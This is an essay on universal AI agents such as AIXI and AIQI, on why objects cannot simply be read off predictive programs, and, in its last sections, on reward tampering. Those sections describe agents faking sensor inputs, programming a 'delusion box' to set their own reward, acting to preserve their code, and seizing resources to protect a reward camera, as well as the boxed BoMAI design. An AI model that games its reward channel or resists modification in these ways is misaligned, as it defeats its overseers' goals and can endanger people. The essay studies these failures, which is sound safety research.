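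Policies with high claims and valid proofs exist. A computer can approximate both the mixture and the best achievable value from below. A policy can run the approximation of the best value for a fixed number of steps and output the result as its claim. It is easy to prove that this claim is never too high, and running more steps brings it arbitrarily close to the best value.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as every policy that meets the three limits and has such a proof, in the sense that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as the policy's in every cycle and after any history. Since a claim is also a lower limit on value, the policy that AIXItl follows in a given cycle is worth at least as much as the highest claim. Hutter sums up the theorem by saying, roughly, that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, this algorithm is one.

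The set-up takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings to check and each takes about l_P² steps. A proof has to describe the policy it is about, so l_P must be much larger than l, and even l_P = 1,000 gives about 10^307 steps. Each later cycle takes far fewer, on the order of 2^l · t. With l = 100, this is about 1.3 × 10^30 times t, a million times less than in the example above, although l now limits the length of policies instead of environments. The agent does the set-up only once, but Hutter concedes that it limits the practical meaning of the bound per cycle.

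The theorem also leaves out policies that might be excellent. A policy may choose good actions quickly but have no quick way to justify a high claim, or its claims may be correct but have no proof short enough to find. AIXItl may also switch policies in any cycle, which causes trouble because the new policy must continue a plan that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

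AIXItl has no separate world-model. Environments appear in the definition of value, and therefore in what the proofs establish, but the algorithm never runs a list of environment programs and tests them against the percepts. "AIXI with limits on its hypotheses" describes the bounded mixture agent, not AIXItl. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Hutter's 2000 paper uses almost the same symbol for the agent that searches over policies as his 2003 paper uses for the bounded mixture agent.

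The difference matters for finding how the agent represents diamonds. The bounded mixture agent at least keeps its hypotheses in a list, separate from its planning. A winning policy in AIXItl is a single program that may contain a model of the world, a table of good responses, or a mixture of the two. The theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel suggests that a policy able to reach many different goals would have to contain a predictive model, but AIXItl's procedure does not separate that model from the rest of the program.

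### An agent outside its world

All three agents are separate from the worlds they interact with. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change how they think. But a real machine runs on hardware that the rest of the world can damage or alter.

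Hutter had already noticed a related problem. A robot might work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop for good before it can learn about recharging. An environment program can represent the shutdown by ignoring all later actions and returning no more rewards. But the planning formula still includes a choice of action in each of those later cycles, as if the agent were still running.

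In AIXI, the assumption is in the max operations, because future actions come from the planner and not from any program on the list. No program on the list could reproduce AIXI exactly, since AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. When the environment contains another AIXI agent, the true environment is therefore not among the hypotheses, and AIXI's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*).

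The bounded mixture agent has the same problem in a finite form. Each hypothesis gets t steps, while the agent itself uses at least 2^l times as many, so a program that simulated the agent's own computer step by step would exceed the time limit. AIXItl defines a policy's value as the reward it would earn, assuming that it keeps running exactly as written and only exchanges actions and percepts with its environment. A policy could contain a description of its own hardware, but its value would not account for the chance that damage to the hardware turns it into a different policy.

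The most direct repair is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. The agent's choice then becomes evidence about the world. In the two-lever example with one cycle left, suppose program A gives probability 1/4 to the agent pulling right, while program B gives it 3/4. If the agent conditions on pulling right, B's share of the weight rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and the average payment from the right lever rises from 4 to 7.2, while the left lever still pays 5. Joint AIXI would therefore pull right where AIXI would pull left, even though pulling a lever does not change which program is correct.

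Joint AIXI's predictions can also fail in a very simple environment. Suppose the reward always equals the action just taken, either 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint mixture never reliably assigns a high probability to the next reward matching the action. AIXI's mixture avoids this failure because it includes a program that copies the action. Rescaling the joint mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 fixes the failure for every deterministic computable environment. The harmful sequences are uncomputable and deliberately constructed to cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

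Another approach expands the list of hypotheses to include the agent itself. Researchers at MIRI did this in 2015 with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how probable a program's output is, even when the program consults the same device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Wyeth and Hutter think well of the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

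Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that gives probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts together. They also prove that a universal predictor exists that can reason about universes containing agents that use that same predictor. This changes how an agent should treat its copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, whereas under the standard theory it should defect.

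This work includes the agent in its own hypotheses but does not make them inspectable, because the agent still uses only the probabilities that each universe assigns to actions and percepts.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead remove the environment model, so their agent, AIQI, does not simulate what would happen next. It uses brute-force induction to predict its own future reward directly. Given the history and a possible action, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the total reward over the next H cycles. Later rewards count for less, and the total is rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted average, but acts at random in a small fraction of cycles.

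The agent learns the correct total for an action only after H cycles, so Kim and Lee insert past totals into the history at intervals of at least H cycles and alternate between several predictors so that one is ready in each cycle. They prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible and stays there. The proof assumes that the true probabilities for the agent's totals are among its hypotheses. These probabilities depend on how the agent itself behaves, so AIQI also faces self-reference, and reflective oracles are again one way to satisfy this assumption.

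AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's behaviour. From a history of that agent's choices, AIQI learns how much reward follows an action when the other agent also makes the later choices, which can be a poor guide to what AIQI could achieve. AIXI can use the same history to learn about the environment and then make its own plan.

Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can come arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run without an explicit world-model. This does not contradict the theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel, which is about agents that can pursue many different goals. AIQI has a single reward signal, and its hypotheses can leave out anything in the world that doesn't affect that signal.

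## Why can no object be read off a program that predicts well?

The bounded mixture agent's hypotheses must predict whole percepts, unlike AIQI's. If the sensor is a camera, a good hypothesis may need a detailed model of the room in front of the lens. Suppose a drawer in that room contains a diamond ring, and one of the surviving programs represents it. The agent runs this program itself, so it can read every symbol on the program's tape at every step. Why can't it tell which symbols represent the ring?

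Some of the reasons apply only to the algorithm, which has no step that looks for rings, and these may be gaps in its design. Others would also prevent a patient analyst from finding the object, meaning a person or machine that can study the program indefinitely, stop it, change its tape and run it again. An obstacle of this second kind would be a reason to give up on using arbitrary programs as world-models.

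### Only the inputs and outputs have an agreed meaning

The programmers of a brute-force agent choose a format for percepts before the search begins. For example, the first 8,000 bits might give the brightness of 1,000 pixels, at eight bits each, and the next eight bits the reward. A program survives only if its output matches the percepts in this format, so the programmers know what every output bit of every surviving program means. Arbital describes this as matching *types*, the kinds of data that a piece of code accepts or returns.

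The format doesn't constrain the work tape. One program may keep the number of rings in the drawer as a binary numeral in cells 500 to 507. Another may write one 1 for each ring, in a place that shifts as the tape fills up. A third may store only the positions of atoms, so the number of rings isn't written anywhere. All three stay on the list if their outputs are right, so programmers can't choose a location or a code in advance and expect it to work for every program. They can only write functions of the percepts, such as the reward or the brightness of the middle pixel.

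Requiring every program to print the number of rings in a new field after each percept would not ensure that the number is correct. The agent never receives the true number, so wrong counts would not rule out any program. Always printing 0 takes only a few extra bits, while working out the count from the program's model probably takes more, so the search would tend to favour programs that always print 0. The field could help only if the agent also received some true counts to test the programs against, and even then someone would have to show that the programs give the right count in cases without labels.

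The argument shows that brute-force induction has no way of reading objects, and that a longer output format would not provide one. It leaves open whether a person could read the programs. Engineers often work out undocumented file formats by changing one thing in a document and seeing which bytes change, and a patient analyst could try the same with a work tape.

### What no observation can settle

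Suppose a sealed box is on the table, and the agent has no way to open it, shake it or learn its weight. A 40-bit program models the box as empty, and a 43-bit program models it with three marbles inside. The two programs predict the same percepts for every possible series of actions. The empty-box program is three bits shorter, so the odds start at 8 to 1 in its favour and are still 8 to 1 after a billion percepts.

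If these are the only two surviving programs, the expected number of marbles is (8/9 × 0) + (1/9 × 3) = 1/3. The method never computes this number, because neither program outputs a count and the mixture averages only what programs output. This part of the difficulty again comes from the format, and someone who could read both tapes could easily work out the answer. They would need both, because the heavier program alone gives a count of 0. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3. If the first value is twice as likely to be the true one, the best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, while the best prediction is the average, 4/9. An agent that wants an expected number of objects must therefore read every hypothesis that carries much weight,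 and each may have its own layout.

Even if we could read the tapes, the observations would not favour one count over the other. The answer of 1/3 comes entirely from the simplicity prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine where the marble program takes 40 bits and the empty-box program takes 43, the expected number is 8/9 × 3, or about 2.7. More data would not bring the two machines' answers closer, because no percept depends on the count.

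Some programs may also not model the inside of the box. Suppose a 38-bit program generates only the outside. In units of 2^(−43), the weights are now 32, 8 and 1, so this program has 78% of the total. If we count it as "no marbles", the expected number of marbles falls to 3/41, or about 0.07, but if we leave it out, the expected number is still 1/3. Anyone reading these programs therefore has to distinguish a program that models an empty box from one that doesn't model the inside.

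The search often favours programs that leave out anything that doesn't affect the percepts, because describing it takes extra bits. But a program built from a few general laws and a starting state may generate the inside of the box along with everything else, and might need extra instructions to skip it. For roughly the same reason, astronomers believe that galaxies still exist after passing out of sight. A theory in which they vanish would need an extra clause.

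The sealed-box example shows that a program can predict well without containing the right objects. The loss bound limits only errors about percepts, but an agent meant to fill the universe with diamond has to care about a great deal of matter it will never observe. People can't see into the box either, so the example isn't a special objection to brute-force induction.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

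In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to settle the question. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs in response to its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether a machine will halt. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever prints a 1. Take any machine M, and write a program that runs M without printing anything and then prints a 1. This program prints a 1 exactly when M halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for other properties of a program's output. If a program that never prints anything lacks the property, choose a program q that has it, and write a program that runs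 M silently and then runs q. If a program that never prints anything has the property, choose a q that lacks it.

The theorem covers only properties that two programs must share whenever their outputs always agree, so it would rule out a general diamond-finder only if "represents a diamond" were such a property. The empty-box program and the marble program always agree, yet only one of them represents marbles, so representing marbles depends on how a program computes, not on what it outputs. Some such properties are easy to decide, such as whether a program uses more than 100 cells in its first thousand steps. Others are undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches its last instruction. We can't tell whether "represents three marbles" is decidable until someone defines it exactly.

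Limits on time and planning weaken the theorem further. If the bounded mixture agent has two actions and looks ten cycles ahead, it can run a deterministic program on all 1,024 possible sequences of actions and record every output and every state of the tape. A computer can then answer any exact question about those runs. Limiting the running time per cycle would not be enough without also limiting the number of cycles. A program can simulate one step of M in each cycle, printing 0 until M halts and 1 afterwards. Each cycle takes little time, but no general algorithm can tell whether the program will ever print 1.

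Rice's theorem also concerns only algorithms that answer correctly for every program. An algorithm could answer correctly for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. Software engineers use such tools to prove that a program will never divide by zero, and accept that the tools will also reject some harmless programs.

Rice's theorem does rule out a general test of whether two programs without these limits will make the same predictions forever, so no algorithm can group together all the hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. The ring in the drawer is a different problem, because we lack a definition of "this tape represents a ring". The theorem neither supplies one nor shows that there can't be one.

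### A short program carries no labels

Programmers make their code readable by naming its parts. In brute-force induction, a name makes the program longer without improving its predictions. The word "marbles" takes 56 bits in ordinary eight-bit characters, so adding it to a program divides the program's weight by 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16. The unlimited list of programs still includes the labelled one, but it also includes a copy labelled "carrots" with the same length, predictions and weight, so even if the winning programs had labels, the method would give us no reason to trust them.

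A program of the shortest possible length also has no visible pattern in its text. Vitányi and Li explain that any regularity would allow a still shorter program, so the shortest descriptions are completely random. This applies to the program's text, not to what happens on the tape when the program runs, so an analyst could look for patterns there instead. A compressed file also looks like noise, but it may open as a clear letter.

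At a conference in Tallinn in 1973, Andrei Kolmogorov suggested a way to separate the meaningful part of data from the noise. It uses a *two-part code*. The first part describes a model, which in Kolmogorov's version is a finite set of strings that includes the data. The second part identifies the data within that set, which takes log2 of the set's size in bits. A larger set can often be described in fewer bits, but it makes the second part longer.

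The *Kolmogorov structure function* describes this trade-off exactly. For data x and a limit of α bits on the model, it is

h(α) = the smallest value of log2 |S|, over all sets S that contain x and have descriptions of at most α bits

where |S| is the number of strings in S. Suppose x is a string of 1,000 bits, of which exactly 100 are ones in random positions. The model lengths in the table are invented, while the 464 bits in the second row follow from the number of ways to place 100 ones among 1,000 positions.

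| Model | Length of model (α) | Bits left to specify, h(α) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones | 35 | 464 | 499 |
| The same, with 100 bits of the second part moved into the model | 135 | 364 | 499 |
| This string alone | 499 | 0 | 499 |

The first 15 bits added to the model shorten the rest of the description by 536 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one bit, so the model is now encoding noise. Kolmogorov's *minimal sufficient statistic* is the shortest model that reaches the lowest total length, here "1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones". It contains all the regularity in the data, and the other 464 bits are like coin tosses.

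For the video of a room, the regular part would contain the drawer, the ring, the lamp and the laws of optics, and the rest would be sensor flicker. This split would help the analyst, who could ignore the flicker, but it would not separate the ring from the drawer. The model is also written as a shortest program, so its text again looks random, and no algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic in general.

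Vitányi and Li add that there are usually many ways to divide data into a meaningful part and a random part. In a painting, the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on the viewer's interests. Kolmogorov's condition selects the division with the shortest adequate model, regardless of whether someone is interested in rings.

A program may also run an interpreter for another program. Suppose a set of physical laws takes 1,000 bits to write for the agent's universal machine but 700 bits in some other language, and an interpreter for that language takes 200 bits. The version with the interpreter is 100 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^100 times the weight of the direct version. Its tape holds a record of a simulated machine, and only the simulated machine's tape holds a record of the room.

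Similarly, when someone plays an old console game on a laptop, the laptop's memory contains a copy of the console's memory, which contains the position of the game's hero. Someone who knows only how laptops store numbers would not find the hero's position there. Programs can stack several such layers, but each layer usually slows the program down, so a time limit makes deep stacks less likely. An interpreter can also appear inside a simulation whose laws the programmers chose, and the inner program could contain reasoners that do the predicting.

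Any method that looks for the room directly on the outer tape fails when the program is an interpreter. An interpreter is less of an obstacle to an analyst, who may notice that one part of the tape never changes and that the machine keeps returning to it for instructions.

### A decoder that finds anything

Reading objects from a program requires a *decoder*, a function from the program's internal states to statements about objects. So far, the difficulty has been a lack of decoders, but if any such function counts as one, there are also far too many.

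A program that only counts cycles, writing 1, 2, 3 and so on, does not represent marbles by any ordinary standard. But someone can write a table that assigns a number of marbles to every cycle, such as three at cycle 1, three at cycle 2 and two at cycle 3. The table is a decoder, because it maps the program's states to statements about marbles. Its author can fill it in with any history of marbles, or with statements about a ring in a drawer or a planet made of diamond.

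The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of freedom in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. For example, a machine without inputs might alternate between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is in a different physical condition in each of those minutes. If "A" means that the rock is in the condition of minute 1, 3, 5 or 7, and "B" means that it is in the condition of minute 2, 4 or 6, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any sequence of states, so Putnam concluded that it is almost empty to say that something carries out a given computation. This counted against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

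David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's reading covers only what happened to occur. A machine's rules also determine what it would do from other states, so a rock carries out those rules only if it would have followed them had it started differently. Chalmers found that this condition isn't strict enough by itself, because a rock with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could meet it for any machine without inputs. He therefore added that the states must have parts. A computer's state consists of many separate cells, each changing according to the contents of certain others. Something carries out the same computation only if it has a separate physical part for each cell and those parts affect one another in the same pattern. Rocks almost never meet that condition for a complicated computation.

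Similar conditions would rule out the marble table. If the analyst stops the counting program at cycle 2, changes its tape and restarts it, the table gives no sensible description of what follows, and no separate part of the tape corresponds to each marble. The ring in the drawer allows a better test because the outputs have a known meaning. The analyst can erase what the decoder identifies as the ring, then run the program on a series of actions that opens the drawer. The predicted picture should show a drawer without a ring. The sealed box can't be tested this way because its contents never affect a percept.

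Limiting the decoder's length also helps. A table of marble counts from 0 to 3 needs two bits per cycle, or 2,000 bits for a thousand cycles, whereas "read the binary number in cells 500 to 507" might take a few dozen bits however long the program runs. But a short decoder can still be nonsense. "Count the 1s on the tape and take the remainder after dividing by four" works on any tape and always gives a number from 0 to 3, but that number has nothing to do with marbles.

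Putnam's argument therefore shows that a definition of the form "a program represents a diamond if some decoder reports one" is useless. An agent with that definition would conclude that all futures contain the same amount of diamond and have no reason to prefer any action. Chalmers's reply shows that reasonable conditions can exclude the most trivial decoders. But his conditions concern which computation a system carries out, not what that computation is about. A simulation of three marbles could be the same computation, step for step, as a simulation of three ball bearings with the same size, weight and finish.

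### What patient analysts have recovered from tiny machines

Some of the best evidence of how far patient study can get with programs that nobody designed comes from the *busy beaver* problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The problem concerns all Turing machines with n states that read and write only 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of zeros. Some run forever. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it halts, called S(n), or BB(n) in much recent work. Finding S(n) means working out whether each machine of that size ever halts.

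A five-state machine has a table of ten rules, and each rule either stops the machine or specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. There are about 16.7 trillion such tables, so specifying one takes about 44 bits, slightly more than the invented program for the marbles. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year, Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the record.

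An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers completed a proof in 2024, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). They removed duplicates and irrelevant variants, which left 181,385,789 machines, and then proved whether each one halts in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. Turing's result rules out an algorithm that decides this for all machines, so they wrote many algorithms that each worked for a large family. An impossibility theorem about all programs may therefore imply little about a particular list of them.

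Most of these algorithms look for a set of tape configurations that is simple to describe, includes every configuration the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine must run forever. The collaborators therefore settled the halting question for most of the machines without having to work out what each one was doing.

All of these algorithms failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Another keeps two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). A third contains a disguised Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time, and its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long. No one had put these counting systems into the machines, and finding them took patient work.

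The six-state machines are harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the problem as unsolved in November 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose importance became clear in June 2024. At certain moments its tape holds a block of a ones, then a zero, then a block of b ones, and exact rules lead from one such moment to the next:

- If b is even, a rises by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
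- If b is odd and a is at least 1, a falls by 1 and b becomes 3(b − 1)/2 + 3.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

Starting from a = 0 and b = 4, the pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. The machine halts only if odd values of b come up so often that a runs out. These rules resemble the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that Antihydra's chance of halting is below one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it runs forever. The busy beaver community calls machines like this Cryptids. Blanchard and colleagues predict that "S(6) will never be proved", deliberately echoing Brady.

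Analysts understand how Antihydra works but still can't settle its behaviour. In an October post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) described an even clearer case, a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. Its designers know what the machine is checking because they built it for that purpose. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever unless ZFC is inconsistent. The reverse is true of many five-state machines, whose behaviour analysts can settle without understanding how they work. Knowing what a tape represents therefore doesn't guarantee being able to predict what the machine will do, or vice versa.

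By August 2026, 1,094 six-state machines were still unsettled, out of about 33 billion in the full list. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used Google's Gemini models to look for rules like Antihydra's in these machines. Their system worked in several stages:

1. Run the machine for five million steps and rewrite each tape as blocks of repeated symbols, so that 11011111111 becomes two ones, a zero and eight ones.
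2. Group the tapes with the same pattern of blocks, ignoring how long the blocks are.
3. Ask a language model to write a short program that predicts the next block lengths from the current ones.
4. Let the model start the machine from tapes of its own choosing, including ones that the machine might never reach by itself, and correct the program.
5. Prove the resulting rules in Lean, another proof checker.

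The fourth stage was essential because Antihydra never reaches a point in its first five million steps where a is 0 and b is odd. A rule based only on those steps would miss the halting case and predict a block of −1 ones. By setting up that tape directly, the model could find out what the machine would do. Chalmers's first condition similarly requires a reading to hold also for states that did not occur.

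The system found and proved exact rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed before, although it is still unknown whether any of them halts. It also proved rules for fifteen machines that people had already studied. The eleven are about 1% of the unsettled six-state machines. The system may have missed rules for the others, because Dos Santos and colleagues looked for only one kind of structure and gave the model only five rounds to correct each guess.

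For the ring in the drawer, this evidence is mixed. Programs of about 50 bits can take experts years to understand, and a hypothesis that models a room would probably be far longer. But the unsettled machines are the fewer than one in 30 million that every known method has failed to settle. Deciding whether a machine will ever halt is also harder than finding out what its tape represents now. And a program selected for predicting a camera's view of a room might be easier to read than one that just happens to run for a long time, though nobody has such a program to check.

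The eleven successes also depended on exact tests. Each guess had to predict every recorded change in the block lengths, and Lean had to accept the proof. Given such tests, a computer with unlimited power could try every rule up to some length. It could try every decoder for diamonds the same way, but someone would first have to specify the test a decoder must pass. Exact rules for the tape would not be enough, since Antihydra's rules are exact and its two numbers don't count anything in the outside world. An analyst with a model of a room could at least start from the predicted pixels and trace which parts of the tape determine them, but no one has yet turned that procedure into a test a computer could apply to an arbitrary program.

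## What happens when such an agent is given a goal about the world?

Without a decoder they can trust, the programmers of a brute-force agent have to state its goal in terms whose format they know. That leaves the agent's percepts and its own actions. They can write any function u that turns a history of actions and percepts into a number, and the agent can then compute the expected value of a plan:

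V(plan) = Σ w(p) · p(h | plan) · u(h)

The sum runs over all surviving programs p and all possible histories h, and w(p) is now the program's current share of the weight. The same function u works for every program, whereas a goal about the amount of diamond might need a different decoder for each.

### Pictures of diamonds

One substitute for diamond is a picture of it. Suppose the agent has a webcam, and the programmers write a function that scores each frame 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has 1,000 cycles left. It could spend 600 cycles building a press that makes real diamonds, or 10 cycles printing a photograph of a diamond and taping it in front of the lens. The press would score 400 and the photograph 990, so the agent prints the photograph.

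The agent has not mistaken the photograph for a diamond, and its best hypothesis may well represent a sheet of paper and a room without diamonds. But the calculation uses only the frames that the hypothesis predicts, where a good photograph of a diamond counts as much as a real one. Arbital suggests that the agent might even build a second machine to seize control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

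The programmers could add a scale and a hardness tester, which a photograph would not pass, but a device could still fake every reading at once by writing the right bits onto the wire that carries them to the agent. If that device took 300 cycles to build, it would score 700, still more than the press. More sensors help only if they make every possible fake, including those the programmers haven't thought of, take more cycles to produce than the real thing.

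### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) generalize this shortcut in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In Ring and Orseau's model, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. Each action combines a command to the outside world with a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

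Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things. They assume that each agent has explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept, from 0 to 1 | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching certain observations as early as possible | Yes, to produce those observations |
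| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the hypotheses that its observations rule out | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per cycle it could get without using the box. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would always get the maximum reward of 1 if the box didn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. That threshold is 2/3 when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9.

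The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each cycle of delay halves the value of its goal. If three cycles of faked observations would count as success and the real task takes thirteen, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough. This agent and the prediction-seeking agent also blind themselves by replacing what they would have seen, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only the reward.

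The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns little about which world lies behind the box from observations it faked itself. Its goal is still a function of its history, so goals of this kind do not always lead to self-deception. They do when the agent can easily write the high-scoring percepts itself. Ring and Orseau think that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be no use for making diamond, since it values a surprising observation equally whether or not any diamond results.

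Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows which environment it is in, though they expect a version that has to learn this to act similarly.

An agent that controls its own reward might still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also model an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the code can change only into a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so it acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

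### Would the agent discover that its reward is a signal?

Ring and Orseau's agents already know about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find such a shortcut for itself. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Decoder. Imagine a magic meter that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the meter, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

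- The reward equals the number on the meter.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test the meter and camera hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the meter shows 0.6 and the reward is 1, the meter hypothesis is false. The camera hypothesis survives because the designers did connect the reward to the camera. The agent's beliefs are correct, and the problem is its goal. More generally, Cohen and colleagues argue that if people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

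Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's prior and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the meter hypothesis is 4 bits shorter, so it has 16 times the weight. Honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and a failed test wastes one cycle. The test has a 1 in 17 chance of raising the reward to 1 for all the remaining cycles and a 16 in 17 chance of losing 0.6. It is worthwhile if more than 24 cycles remain. If the meter hypothesis were 40 bits shorter, more than 1.6 trillion cycles would have to remain.

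Once the camera hypothesis has won, the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents, asteroids and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would eventually leave people without the energy they need to survive. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
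2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against hypotheses about the physical signal, such as the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test such hypotheses cheaply.
5. If we can't find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

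Some critics object that an agent trained with rewards may not be trying to get reward, and so may not form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Most people, for example, don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward circuits. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, and that an agent that had to master one unfamiliar video game after another could succeed only by finding out what produces the score and pursuing it. The objection does not apply to AIXI, whose planning formula maximises predicted reward directly, but it may apply to trained neural networks.

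Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever played chess could be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard, since a description of Earth with a computer running chess on it is much longer. An agent that works in the real world has to model much of Earth anyway, so the bias should be smaller. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the one that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They expect the agent to come to favour this hypothesis because it is true. That is likely but not guaranteed, since the agent may see the evidence only if it runs the right test. With an unlucky choice of universal machine, the bias could be so large that the test never seems worth running.

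The fourth assumption fails for an agent that plans only a few cycles ahead, as in the example with 24 cycles. Cohen later noticed that it also fails if no test is possible. An agent that stops receiving rewards, and knows it, can't find out which hypothesis is right. The best it can do is maximise the weighted average, so it might protect a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while also trying to raise the number on the meter. Cohen considers such designs promising, though the agent loses the chance to learn more about its goal.

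### When a reward is enough

Reward has an advantage over a goal about diamond because, as with Soares's button, a supervisor can reward the agent for making diamond without anyone having to define diamond or interpret a hypothesis. In an unsigned comment on Arbital's article, a reader argues that hard-coding a definition of diamond would never have worked, and that an agent could learn what a word refers to from its perceptions and revise its beliefs about this as its physics improved. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem. Learning from labels also has the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because "this is diamond" and "someone will label this as diamond" fit the same labels until the agent can influence the labelling.

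A reward works as long as the agent has no easier way to get it than doing the job. This condition holds for many weak agents because they can't find or carry out the shortcuts, and it holds for Soares's indestructible box by assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to meet it with a physical setup. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI can't affect the outside world before then, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about, so it has no reason to seek power outside.

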